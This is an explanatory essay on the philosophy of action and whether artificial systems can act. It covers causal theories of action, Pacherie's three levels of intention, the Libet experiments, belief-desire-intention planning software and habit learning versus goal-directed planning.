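# Action Theory and Artificial Agents: Intention, Freedom and the Capacity to Act

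## What it means to act, and what it would mean for a machine to act

The philosophy of action studies actions, the things agents do as opposed to what merely happens to them. Agency is the capacity to act, and philosophers disagree about what that capacity requires. The modern debate took shape in the 1950s and 1960s around ordinary adult human beings, whose status as agents hardly anyone doubted, and later spread to infants, spiders and bacteria. It now extends to software, because engineers and companies describe many computer programs as "agents" that "act", "decide" and "choose". Action theory ought to help in judging whether those words are literally true of the programs, although philosophers developed it for creatures very unlike software.

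Discussions of action usually start with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question about what remains of the fact that someone raises her arm once we take away the fact that her arm goes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic form of the problem. Pacherie (2012), in *Action*, imagines an arm that rises because of a muscle spasm, or because somebody pulls a string on the wrist. The movement might look just like a greeting from across the room, but the arm's owner has done nothing. The same contrast applies to thinking. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), compares reasoning one's way to a solution with having the solution turn up unbidden while the mind wanders. So an action need not involve limbs, which matters when we ask whether a machine without limbs can act.

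The verb "to do" covers more than action. People cough, blink and thrash about in seizures, and in a weak sense they "do" all these things, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they are usually passive when this happens. Machines can show a similar-looking distinction, since an artificial system may produce one output through learning and another through a glitch in its circuits. Wong accepts that we can tell these apart but denies that this alone makes the first output something the system actively did.

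### Causes, reasons and the question "why?"

Donald Davidson answered in 1963 that the difference lies in what causes the movement. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. On Davidson's account, that desire and belief show what counted in favor of going from Larry's point of view, and they also cause him to go.

Davidson argued that the desire must cause the action, because Larry could have had more than one reason for the trip. He might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip. If he in fact went for the haircut and not for the soda, then on Davidson's view only the causal role of the haircut desire can explain the difference. The resulting view, the causal theory of action, holds that a movement is an action when suitable mental states,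 such as a belief and a desire, cause it in the right way. In 2012 Pacherie described this approach as the dominant one. Many of its later defenders add intention to the causes. An intention, in their sense, is a commitment to doing something that ends deliberation and guides what the agent does until she finishes or gives up.

Davidson also held that a single event can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone flips a switch, lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. This is one action with three descriptions, and it is not intentional under the description "alerting the burglar". He thought that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that the rest is up to nature. Anyone who applies his theory to a program has to decide what takes the place of the bodily movement.

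In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an act is intentional if a certain question "why?" applies to it, the kind that asks for a reason. Her example is a man moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why again, he says he is getting water to a house. Asked once more, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there, because he thinks their deaths will bring world peace. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally, and together they lay out the order of means and ends. If he had replied to "why are you pumping water?" that he had no idea he was pumping water, his act would not have been intentional under that description.

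For Anscombe, an agent knows what he is doing without having to watch himself, and this knowledge is part of the action and helps make it the action it is. A chatbot's ability to answer any "why?" within seconds is therefore not enough to pass this test. A plausible story composed afterwards would fail, whether it came from a person or a machine.

### The climber and the spider

The causal theory has a well-known problem, which Davidson was among the first to point out. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. They caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make. Yet he did not let go on purpose, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, he performed no action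 at all.

Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains. In another stock example, a man driving to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not kill his uncle intentionally, but he was certainly acting, because he was driving. The climber's case is a deeper problem because the deviation comes before any action.

The causal theory therefore depends on what "in the right way" means, and its defenders have tried to define it. Some require that the intention be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. Others require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was deliberately letting go would have moved his hands differently on a stickier rope, whereas the nervous climber's hands would have gone slack all the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution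 is generally accepted. Some of Anscombe's followers conclude that nobody can construct an action from components that are not already actions, although critics reply that non-causal accounts face similar problems.

Harry Frankfurt, writing in 1978, thought that causal theorists should study what happens during a movement instead of what happened before it. For him, an action is a movement that the agent guides, so the movement of the climber's hands was not an action, because nobody was guiding it. Guiding does not require constant interference. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and touch nothing, but she still guides the car as long as she is ready to intervene.

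Frankfurt's other example is a spider, which controls the movements of its legs when it walks across a table. If a boy ties strings to the legs and moves them in the same pattern, the spider does nothing. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast as the one between raising an arm and having it rise, and he inferred that an account of action cannot rely on faculties that only people have. The inference depends on spiders lacking intentions, and *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that they do. Defenders of the causal theory reply instead that intentions can provide guidance, so their theory can accommodate Frankfurt's point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists half a dozen who have argued this.

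It is hard to say whose guidance a machine's movements are under. An autopilot can easily correct its course against disturbance for hours, but the human body also has many mechanisms that make useful adjustments. Pupils widen when the light fades, and Frankfurt did not count this as something the person does, because the mechanism, not the person, guides it. To apply his account to an autopilot, we would need to know whether the guidance belongs to any agent over and above the mechanism.

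### Two meanings of "agent"

That worry does not come up in computer science, where the word "agent" has a much less demanding meaning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard textbook of the field, define artificial intelligence as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". Such an agent implements a function that maps its history of inputs to an output. Anything that senses its surroundings and affects them qualifies, even a light switch with a motion detector. The definition works for engineers because it identifies what they have to specify (the inputs, the outputs and the rule that connects them) without committing them to any view about minds.

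It cannot also serve as evidence that the system acts in the philosopher's sense, though people often use it that way. Wong complains that the textbook begins from an undefended premise, and he separates two problems that philosophers have tended to conflate: identifying which parts of a system's behaviour are its actions, and determining whether the system can act at all. Philosophers went straight to the first problem because the second never seemed pressing with healthy adults. With machines they have to begin with the second, since nothing a system does can be its action if it has no capacity to act.

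Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium where philosophers and AI researchers discussed the double meaning of "agent". The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre explained that philosophers usually expect an agent to pursue ends of its own, while in computer science an AI agent is a system that uses tools, reasoning and live information to carry out tasks set by somebody else. Confusion arises when a listener hears that an AI agent has "decided" something and assumes that it has ends of its own.

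Language-model agents prompt most of this discussion today. Each is built around a language model, a neural network that developers have trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then trained further using human feedback. The model itself takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary computer program connects it to tools such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The program gives the model a user's task, some standing instructions and a list of the tools. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes all of it back to the model. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the output contains a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Because the text includes the record of earlier steps, an error message at one step can change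 the output at the next. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that the end goals of current AI agents come mostly from the people operating them, and that the systems have latitude in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

### The argument that a claim of machine action needs

Suppose someone holds that such a system, when it deletes a folder or books a flight, acts in the philosopher's sense as well as the engineer's. She needs an argument of roughly this form:

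1. Whatever meets condition C acts.
2. This machine meets condition C.
3. So this machine acts.

The logic is fine, and the only difficulties are choosing C and showing that the machine meets it. C might be Davidson's condition, that a belief and a desire cause the output in the right way. Or it might be a cluster of capacities like the one Chai and Railton propose, which includes representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning from unexpected results and doing all this more or less without outside control.

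The first premise can fail because philosophers drew C from human cases. In humans, any capacity comes with much else, including a body, needs and a life that can go badly. A condition might therefore reliably identify agents among people without being what makes them agents. For example, when a person can hold a conversation, we rightly conclude that she can think, and thinking is plausibly a kind of acting. Wong cites a 2024 experiment in which judges took GPT-4, then a leading language model, for a human 54% of the time, and took real humans for human 67% of the time. Wong observes that people remained unconvinced of GPT-4's agency despite this near-success. A higher score might not have convinced them either, because they doubted that talking like a person is enough.

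Sceptics about machines can make the corresponding mistake. They argue that nothing acts *unless* it meets C, and that machines do not meet it. For a long time the prevailing view in philosophy was that action requires reason and reason requires language, which rules out chatbots' mindless predecessors, but also every spider and newborn child. Wong calls this kind of view chauvinism. Someone who argues that machines can act needs a sufficient condition for action, while a sceptic needs a necessary one, and a theory may provide only one of them.

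The second premise fails if the machine only appears to meet C, and people can see agency where there is none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers readily described simple geometrical shapes moving on a screen as though they were agents. Language models are harder to judge than moving shapes because their training material consists largely of text that agents wrote. According to Facal, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued at the May 2026 symposium that these models reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and that their resemblance to agents is no evidence that they have beliefs, desires or intentions.

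Whether she is right depends partly on what beliefs are. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is what makes its behaviour predictable. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. But most defenders of the causal theory require internal states that really represent the world, and it is far from obvious that any artificial system has them. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about the second premise. Even if a machine had the right internal states, a causal theorist would still have to rule out that its output came about in the way the climber's hands came loose.

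Four positions on agency each offer a different candidate for C. Elisabeth Pacherie and Mehdi Khamassi take an action to be behaviour guided by intentions. Helen Steward objects that the causal theory leaves the agent out of the action, and she takes agency to be an animal's power to settle what its body does. Xabier Barandiaran, Matteo Mossio and others hold that an agent is a system that keeps itself in existence through its own activity, as a bacterium does. Luciano Floridi defines an agent broadly, without requiring mental states, and Leonard Dung measures agency along several dimensions. Both look to what a system can do, so a machine might have some agency before anyone has decided whether it has a mind.

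## Action as movement guided by intentions: Pacherie and Khamassi

Davidson explains an action largely by what causes the movement to start. On his account, a desire and a belief cause the arm to go up, and physiologists can explain how the hand then reaches the top shelf. Elisabeth Pacherie, a philosopher of cognitive science in Paris, keeps the causal theory but thinks it needs to include the physiology. In her view, the states that make a movement an action continue to shape it until the agent finishes or gives up.

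Pacherie has worked on action with Mehdi Khamassi, who studies learning in animals and robots. Their chapter, "L'action", is the first on a mental function in the French textbook *La cognition* (Collins, Andler and Tallon-Baudry, 2018), whose editors treat research on robots and artificial intelligence as continuous with research on living brains. Pacherie set out her own account in a series of papers, starting from the problems with explaining actions by beliefs and desires alone.

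Davidson at first held that to act with an intention is just for one's action to stand in the right relation to one's desires and beliefs. This account does not cover intentions that people have not yet acted on. Somebody can intend today to visit Rome next spring and then never go, so there is an intention but no action for it to be an aspect of. Pacherie's 2012 chapter takes a second difficulty from the philosophers David Israel, John Perry and Syun Tutiya. Brutus wants to kill Caesar and correctly believes that Caesar is to his left and that a stab in the chest would be fatal, but he makes the wrong movement and misses. His beliefs are all true, so a theory that mentions only beliefs and desires cannot explain the miss.

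### What an intention does that a desire does not

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are a kind of mental state in their own right, distinguished from desires by their functions. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to visit her sister on Friday by train or by car, and on Monday she settles on the early train. She then stops weighing the two and will not normally start again unless she learns something new, such as that the drivers are on strike. She now has to work out other things, such as when to set the alarm, and she can no longer agree to a meeting on Friday morning. So an intention ends deliberation about what to do, persists, prompts deliberation about how to do it, and coordinates her activities with one another and with those of other people.

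Her desires do none of this. She can want both to catch the early train and to sleep until ten without being confused, but if she *intends* both, something has gone wrong. In *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, Pacherie (2006) distinguishes three kinds of consistency that a plan ought to have. Its parts must fit together, and the whole must fit the agent's beliefs about the world and her other current projects.

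Many people fail these tests and still have intentions. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, therefore treats consistency as a standard that intentions ought to meet, rather than a requirement for being an intention. But she argues that "ought" implies "can". An intention can be consistent with a belief only if the two share a form of representation, which she takes to be conceptual. A machine could therefore have intentions even if its plans were incoherent, provided its states were of a kind that could be consistent with one another.

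Other philosophers held that intentions also start, sustain and guide an action, and monitor its progress. Because these functions begin when the ones Bratman described end, several of these philosophers split intentions into two kinds. In Alfred Mele's terms, a *distal* intention concerns what one will do later, and a *proximal* intention concerns what one is doing now. This distinction also accounts for the person who gets up mid-thought and starts pacing around the room. She had no plan to pace, but she could have formed a proximal intention at that moment.

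Pacherie accepts the split between distal and proximal intentions, but she thinks the distal intention remains active throughout the action, whereas earlier theorists tended to assume that its role ended once the proximal intention began. She also thinks there is a third level beneath both, the motor intention, which most philosophers had left out.

### Getting a glass of water

In *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency*, Pacherie (2007) uses the example of a person who wants a drink of water.

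She is at her desk when she decides to get some water. At this point her distal intention represents a type of action, *getting a drink of water*, as opposed to eating something or drinking milk. It doesn't specify a particular glass or movement. A person can also form a distal intention for next week or for her retirement. She has to remember it until it is time to act, and people sometimes forget, as when they find themselves in the kitchen with no idea why they came.

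When the time comes, she has to fit the plan to her surroundings. The proximal intention represents *this* glass, on *that* shelf, and reaching for it *now*. In Pacherie's other example, someone who plans a trip to the hairdresser days ahead does not know where she will be when she sets out, so she has to wait until the day to think about taking this bus and getting off at that stop. A proximal intention thus takes the plan and what the agent currently perceives as inputs, and adds what she remembers about the movements she can make, to form a more definite representation of what to do.

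Proximal intentions work at the speed of explicit perception and thought, so the faster an action is, the less of it a person can consciously control. A pianist, for example, has to keep up with the piece, and a tennis player has very little time to decide how to return a serve.

Unlike these two kinds of intention, motor intentions include details such as how the finger joints move. Neuroscientists call them motor representations. They represent the glass's position as the reach needed to get to it, and its width as the grip needed to hold it. They also reflect what the person will do next. She picks up a cup differently if she is going to drink from it than if she is going to turn it upside down. In 2006 Pacherie placed these representations in a "neurological micro-present" that only partly overlaps the present we experience.

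An experiment by Yves Rossetti and colleagues shows that processes on the two time scales can conflict. Participants pointed at a green target, which on some trials jumped to a new place, changed colour, or did both just as the hand began to move. They had to follow the target if it only jumped, but stop if it changed colour. When it did both, in a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, participants' hands swerved towards the new position instead of stopping, which surprised and frustrated them. Pacherie concludes that motor intentions have dynamics of their own, which proximal intentions do not entirely control.

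All three intentions are active while the woman drinks. The distal intention exercises what Pacherie calls rational control, making sure that the action still serves its purpose and does not conflict with the agent's other values. For example, someone who intends to surprise a friend by arriving on time for once may drop the idea if he finds he would have to speed through crowded streets. The proximal intention exercises situational control over the woman's immediate goal in the scene as she sees it, and the motor intention handles fine adjustments.

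Not every action needs all three levels. Routine actions can start from a motor intention alone. A person may notice halfway that she is filling a glass and decide to carry on, and from then on a proximal intention controls an action it did not start.

### How the movement stays on course

To explain the control itself, Pacherie borrows an idea that engineers developed for robots and other automatic systems and that neuroscientists later applied to people. The brain, on this view, contains two kinds of internal model. An *inverse* model starts from a goal and the current situation and computes the commands that would bring the goal about. A *forward* model runs the other way. It receives a copy of each command and predicts what will happen if the muscles carry it out. The system can then make three comparisons:

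- Goal against prediction. Feedback from the senses arrives late, so the system can correct a movement sooner if it responds to a predicted error. The same comparison allows people to rehearse an action without performing it.
- Prediction against feedback. A mismatch here shows that the forward model was wrong and helps to improve it. It also helps to separate changes that the agent's own movement caused from changes in the world.
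- Goal against feedback. The difference between what the agent was after and what she got serves to improve the inverse model, which is how people learn to move better.

Pacherie proposes extending this established account of fine movements to higher levels of action. At the distal level, predictions are also compared with outcomes, but both are thoughts ("the kitchen will have clean glasses") rather than continuous quantities such as the position of the hand. The internal models at that level are a person's general knowledge of how things and people behave, along with her picture of her own values and habits. Pacherie says less about how comparison works at the upper levels, and there is less evidence for them than for the lowest.

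The evidence is better on what happens when the lowest level fails. Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw a line to a target with a stylus. The participants could not see their hands, only the line on a screen, which the experimenters secretly tilted to the left or right. When the tilt was small, participants corrected for it accurately without noticing. Asked afterwards which way their hand had moved, they gave the direction they had seen on the screen. They began to monitor their hands deliberately only when the tilt exceeded about 14 degrees on average. Pacherie takes this to show that when automatic correction keeps failing, control passes up to the proximal intention. When conscious adjustments fail too, the agent has to revise her plan.

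Suppose the woman who wants a glass of water reaches for a glass that is heavier than it looks. Her hand tightens before she notices anything. She then finds that the glass is stuck to the shelf, so she steadies the shelf with her other hand. When the tap turns out to be dry, she has to decide whether juice will do.

Pacherie also uses this machinery to explain Frankfurt's claim that guidance is a characteristic of how "the systems we are" operate. She finds the claim cryptic and proposes to understand guidance as motor control. An action in the minimal sense is then a bodily movement together with the motor intention that causes and guides it. Such an action is intentional if a proximal intention causes and guides it in turn.

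Pacherie argues that motor intentions count as intentions, even though they have no propositional content and agents are mostly unaware of them, because they have three core features of intentions. A motor intention represents a goal and the means to it, succeeds when the world comes to match it, and causes what it represents. These features seem enough to exclude the widening of the pupils, provided that nothing in the reflex represents a goal.

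A harder case is anarchic hand syndrome, in which damage to the frontal lobe leaves a patient with a hand that grasps nearby objects against her will. Because the grasping is well aimed and controlled, it seems to qualify as a minimal action on Pacherie's definition, although the patient would say that it is not hers. So we may be able to use the definition to identify an action but not whose action it is, which was also the worry about the autopilot.

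### Back to the climber

Defenders of the causal theory still have to explain why the nervous climber's loss of grip was not an action. Pacherie finds at least a partial answer in theories that distinguish distal from proximal intentions. These theories let us require that the result come about in the way the agent's plan specifies, and that the chain of causes from a distal intention to the movement pass through the relevant proximal intentions.

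The first requirement deals with a case of Mele's that Pacherie quotes earlier in the chapter. Ann wants to wake her husband by making a loud noise. While feeling around in the dark for something to make it with, she knocks over a lamp, and the crash wakes him. Her desire helps to cause his waking, but she does not wake him intentionally, because knocking over the lamp was not part of her plan.

The climber fails the second requirement because he never formed an intention to loosen his grip *now*. But suppose he did, and this intention unnerved him so much that he lost his grip. A theory with only two kinds of intention could not easily explain why this still isn't an action. Pacherie's third level can, because no motor intention to open the fingers was guiding them as they slipped. If the rope had been sticky, nothing would have compensated for the resistance.

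This is an improvement on Davidson, who gave up on spelling out "the right way". But the problem remains in the relation between one level and the next. The distal intention has to produce the proximal one, and the proximal one the motor one, and presumably each could do so by a fluke. A man's intention to wave might excite him so much that it accidentally set off a motor program for waving. Pacherie acknowledges in the 2012 chapter that somebody has to say what an appropriate transition between intentions is. The part of "in the right way" that is still unexplained is smaller, and scientists can at least study it.

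### From a plan in concepts to a motor command

The lower of the two transitions is the difficult one because it connects two very different kinds of state. A plan is made of concepts, while a motor representation is in a format suited to driving muscles, and there is evidence that one does not translate easily into the other. The neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a patient, DF, who could not recognise everyday objects or tell whether two shapes were the same. Yet when they asked her to post a card through a slit, she turned it to the correct angle, using information that was not available to her conscious vision.

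The motor system is also partly isolated from the rest of the mind. For example, visual illusions that fool people's eyes do not, at first, much affect their hand movements. But the isolation cannot be complete, because then intentions could never start a movement, and what we know about an object's function would not affect how we pick it up. The question is how conceptual content can influence the motor system.

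In 2008 Pacherie adopted a suggestion from the philosopher John Campbell. When the woman attends to the glass, she is aware of where it is. Her motor system also represents where things are, so her attention can give it a target, "the object at that location". This explains how her hand goes to the right object, but not how it does the right thing there, since she could equally well push the glass over.

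Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia later named this the interface problem and offered a solution. They suggested that an intention can include a demonstrative, as in the thought "do *that*", where "that" picks out an action by pointing at a motor representation of it. Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie replied in 2017 that this presupposes what it ought to explain, namely how the right motor representation is selected. The intention can point at that representation only if it is already available.

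Pacherie and Khamassi propose that the connection is made through learning. Someone who has learned to serve at tennis has acquired a motor schema, a general pattern for serving with gaps for details such as direction and force. Her concept of a serve is linked to that schema, so she can use the concept to perform a serve. A spectator may have a concept that is good enough to recognise a serve but is not linked to any schema. When the player intends to serve, the concept activates the schema, and what she sees of the court fills in the gaps.

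That is plausible for practised actions, and it correctly predicts that knowing what a trill is does not enable a beginner to play one. It is less clear what happens when someone carries out an unfamiliar action from a verbal description. Presumably she assembles it from schemas she already has, but then something must choose and arrange them, which raises a version of the question again.

### Does the agent have to be conscious of the intention?

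Motor intentions, if they count as intentions, are mostly not conscious. Proximal intentions usually are, but a driver on a familiar road may change gear or slow for a bend without being aware of intending to. She becomes aware of the intention when the brakes fail to respond. Distal intentions often result from conscious deliberation, but a person can keep acting for a while after forgetting the intention that started the action, like the person lost in her own kitchen.

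A well-known experiment seemed to show that even when people are conscious of an intention, the awareness comes too late to affect what they do. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked participants to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. When participants had not planned the movement in advance, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it, and they dated their wish to about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing an act roughly a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to perform it. He thought this still left time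 to consciously veto the movement.

Pacherie suspects that sceptics about the conscious will have relied on too simple a picture of what it is like to act. In terms of her three levels of intention, each participant in Libet's experiment had formed a conscious distal intention before the recording began, by agreeing to flex a wrist at some point in the next few minutes. Libet's result does not challenge that intention, without which nobody would have moved. At most, it concerns the choice of when to move, in a task where one moment was as good as another.

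In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene raised a more basic doubt about whether the build-up is a sign of any decision. Brain activity fluctuates constantly. Suppose that the instruction to move at some point keeps this activity fairly near a threshold, and that a movement follows whenever a random fluctuation takes it across. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging backwards, so they would be looking only at stretches that ended at the threshold. Averaging enough of these would produce a smooth ramp, even if nothing in the brain was committed to moving when the ramp began.

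Schurger and colleagues built a model that worked this way, and it reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also tested it on people who were waiting to move spontaneously, interrupting them with a click that they had to respond to at once. If the model is right, the quickest responses should come when activity has already drifted close to the threshold. The recordings before those responses did show such a drift.

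On this interpretation, the commitment to move comes much closer to the time when people report their wish to move. Schurger and colleagues did not show that the conscious wish causes the movement, but they removed the main reason for thinking that the brain had decided half a second earlier, and with it the most striking evidence that conscious intentions play no causal role in action.

### Feeling that one did it

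People who act usually have a sense of agency, the experience of controlling their own actions and, through them, events in the world. This experience does not reliably show who acted. In his 2026 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard explains that people can feel they did something they did not do, and can do something without feeling responsible for the outcome. Some patients with psychosis experience their actions as the work of an outside force. More rarely, patients believe they control events they have no influence on.

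The comparisons that keep a movement on course may also produce this feeling. On this account, the agent experiences the movement as her own when sensory feedback matches the forward model's prediction. Haggard accepts that prediction plays a key role, but he points out that a perfect match gives an error of zero, so the comparison has no output. Someone who has cooked a soufflé certainly has a positive experience of the result, and it is hard to see how the absence of a signal could produce that experience.

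He also describes a way to study the sense of agency without asking participants "Did you do that?", which is an odd question when nobody else could have done it. Participants press a key while watching a clock hand, and 250 milliseconds later they hear a tone. When they judge the times, they place the keypress slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the interval seems shorter than it was. The effect is absent when the movement is passive, and weaker when somebody has coerced the participant.

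Some of this shift is caused by what happens after the action. When the key usually produced a tone, people misjudged the time of the keypress even on trials where no tone came, which suggests that they were predicting the tone. But when the tone was less likely, they misjudged the time of the keypress only if the tone occurred. Libet's 200 milliseconds rest on the same kind of report, which is another reason to treat them with caution.

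The feeling of having acted is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Even if machines have no such feeling, it does not follow that they do not act.

### Cats, infants and the minimum for agency

The account so far has started with a person who has plans and worked down to simpler cases. In *Agency* (2026), a short book for Cambridge University Press, Pacherie argues that because philosophers started this way, taking human intentional action as the model case, they find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. They can list what a cat lacks, but the list doesn't explain what the cat is doing when it pounces. Pacherie then asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to be genuine agency.

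She had reviewed the candidates a year earlier, in her entry on action for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. There she reports a large consensus that the causal theory, though once dominant, is a poor basis for a unified account of action. It leaves out mental actions such as doing sums in one's head. It also tends to require intentions with propositional content, which excludes birds building nests and infants reaching for toys, although both plainly act on purpose.

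Two conditions remain: the behaviour must aim at something, and the creature must control it, as Frankfurt required. The creature needs to represent its goal, but the representation could be motor, perceptual or map-like, and need not be a thought the creature could put into words. Recent work connects control with abilities such as holding information in mind, switching between tasks and suppressing a response. Some researchers think species differ in agency because they differ in the kinds of control they have.

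Psychologists can test for the first condition by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food worthless to it, for example by letting it eat its fill. If the rat stops pressing, the expected result was guiding its behavior. A heavily trained rat will often keep pressing, which suggests that the sight of the lever now triggers the response by itself. Experimenters can look for this difference between goal-directed and habitual control in animals without language, and there is no obvious reason why they could not look for it in machines.

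Pacherie grants that some artificial systems plan well, represent goals and have robust control over what they do. But she does not conclude that current machines are agents in the same way as the cat, because designers impose the machines' goals from outside. She mentions attempts to breed robots over many generations in the hope that they will acquire their own goals, and regards it as an open question whether this or any other method will succeed. The three-level model, however, does not require a goal to originate within the system. A state counts as a distal intention because of how it affects later reasoning and movement, regardless of who first suggested the glass of water. If imposed goals disqualify a machine as an agent, the reason has to come from another part of the theory of agency.

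## Intention built into planning software and robots

If an intention is whatever ends deliberation, persists and shapes later planning, an engineer can try to build one. Several engineers tried within a few years of Bratman's 1987 book, because they needed robots that reconsidered their plans rarely enough to get things done but often enough to notice, for example, that the office awaiting a parcel had closed. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for software with limited time to compute, in which the plans it has already adopted filter out conflicting options.

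### A persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined the idea precisely in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their paper opens with a story about Willie, a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. Willie agrees but never brings it, explaining that it intended to but decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed. This time the owner changes his mind, but Willie brings the beer anyway. After another repair, Willie fetches the last bottle in the house, smashes it on the way back and rolls off. Its specification required it to drop any commitment that became impossible, and smashing the bottle made this one impossible.

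Cohen and Levesque build their definition on what they call a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that something be the case if:

- it has the goal that this be true at some later time;
- it believes that this is not true now;
- it will keep the goal at least until it believes either that it has come true or that it never will.

A robot with such a goal could not simply wander off, as Willie did the first time, but it might still bring a beer that nobody wants. Cohen and Levesque call this commitment fanatical and offer a second version, in which the agent may also drop the goal when it stops believing some further condition, such as that its owner wants a beer. They also require an agent's goals to be consistent, so a robot that knew smashing the bottle would prevent its delivery could not choose to smash it while it still had the goal of delivering it.

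On this account, intending an action means having a persistent goal to do it and to believe, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If Ann intends to wake her husband but wakes him by accidentally knocking over a lamp in the dark, she has not carried out her intention, because she did not believe she was about to wake him.

The definition also distinguishes intended effects from expected side effects. A woman who goes to the dentist may be certain that the drill will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. Being in pain is not a persistent goal of hers, because if she learned that the drill was painless, she would not look for another way to get hurt.

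All of this explains intention in terms of beliefs and goals, which Cohen and Levesque take for granted. Their logic describes how an agent's intentions should behave if it has beliefs and goals, but we can't use it to determine whether a given machine has them.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

A programmer also needs a procedure, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described one in *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995). BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Their program stores its "beliefs" as facts about the current state of the world and its "desires" as objectives. It also has a library of plans a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions under which it applies, and a series of steps. An "intention" is a plan the program has adopted but not yet finished, along with any smaller plans it has started in order to complete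 one of the steps.

Suppose a delivery robot on the ground floor receives a request to take a parcel to Room 12, which is upstairs. The program then goes through the following loop:

1. It looks for plans that the request triggers, and finds one that uses the lift and one that uses the ramp.
2. It compares these options and selects the lift, which is quicker.
3. It adds the lift plan to its intentions.
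4. It carries out one step of the plan, which is to drive to the lift.
5. It collects new events. A sensor signal indicates that the lift is out of order.
6. It removes whatever it has achieved. The robot is at the lift, so the sub-goal of getting there goes.
7. It removes whatever has become impossible. The lift plan goes, but the goal of delivering the parcel stays, because the ramp is still open.

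The loop then starts again, and this time the ramp is the only option. If somebody now asks the robot to be in the basement within a minute, the program can reject the request because it conflicts with the delivery. If the woman in Room 12 sends a message that she has already picked up the parcel, the program deletes the delivery at step 6.

This is recognisably the role that Bratman described, and the approach also works on practical problems. Rao and Georgeff applied it to managing arrivals at Sydney airport, with a separate software agent for each incoming aircraft.

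The loop leaves open how often the program should reconsider the intentions it has already adopted. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in a simulated grid world, where agents scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. "Bold" agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly, while "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step, did better when it changed fast. So commitment can be useful to something that needs time to plan, whether or not it is conscious or has a language.

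### Planning and habit

A programmer supplies the plans in Rao and Georgeff's loop. Khamassi's own work is about how animals and robots learn what to do. The important distinction there is between goal-directed control, choosing actions by the present value of their expected results, and habitual control, repeating actions that brought a reward before. In *Toward Self-Aware Robots*, Chatila, Renaudo and colleagues (2018) illustrate habitual control with someone whose fingers keep entering an old PIN after the code has changed.

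A standard rule for learning habits, called Q-learning, is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is a stored estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After the action, the learner receives a reward r (possibly zero) and enters a new situation s′. It multiplies the stored value of the best action available there by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and adds r to get a new estimate. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α determines how much of that difference the learner corrects. The rule doesn't store what the reward was or which situation the action led to.

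A planner does store this. It has a model of the world made up of T, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and R, the reward for arriving there. It calculates the value of an action from the model:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The sum includes all the situations that might result. The planner repeats the calculation for every situation until the values settle, which can take far more computing than looking up a number.

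Suppose an action ends a task and has always brought a reward worth 10, so both systems value it at 10. The reward then becomes worthless. Once the planner's model includes this change, R is 0, and the action's value drops to 0 before the planner tries it again. The habit learner has to try the action to update its value. If α is 0.1, the value after one trial is 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10), which is 9. It takes seven trials for the value to fall below 5 and 22 for it to fall below 1.

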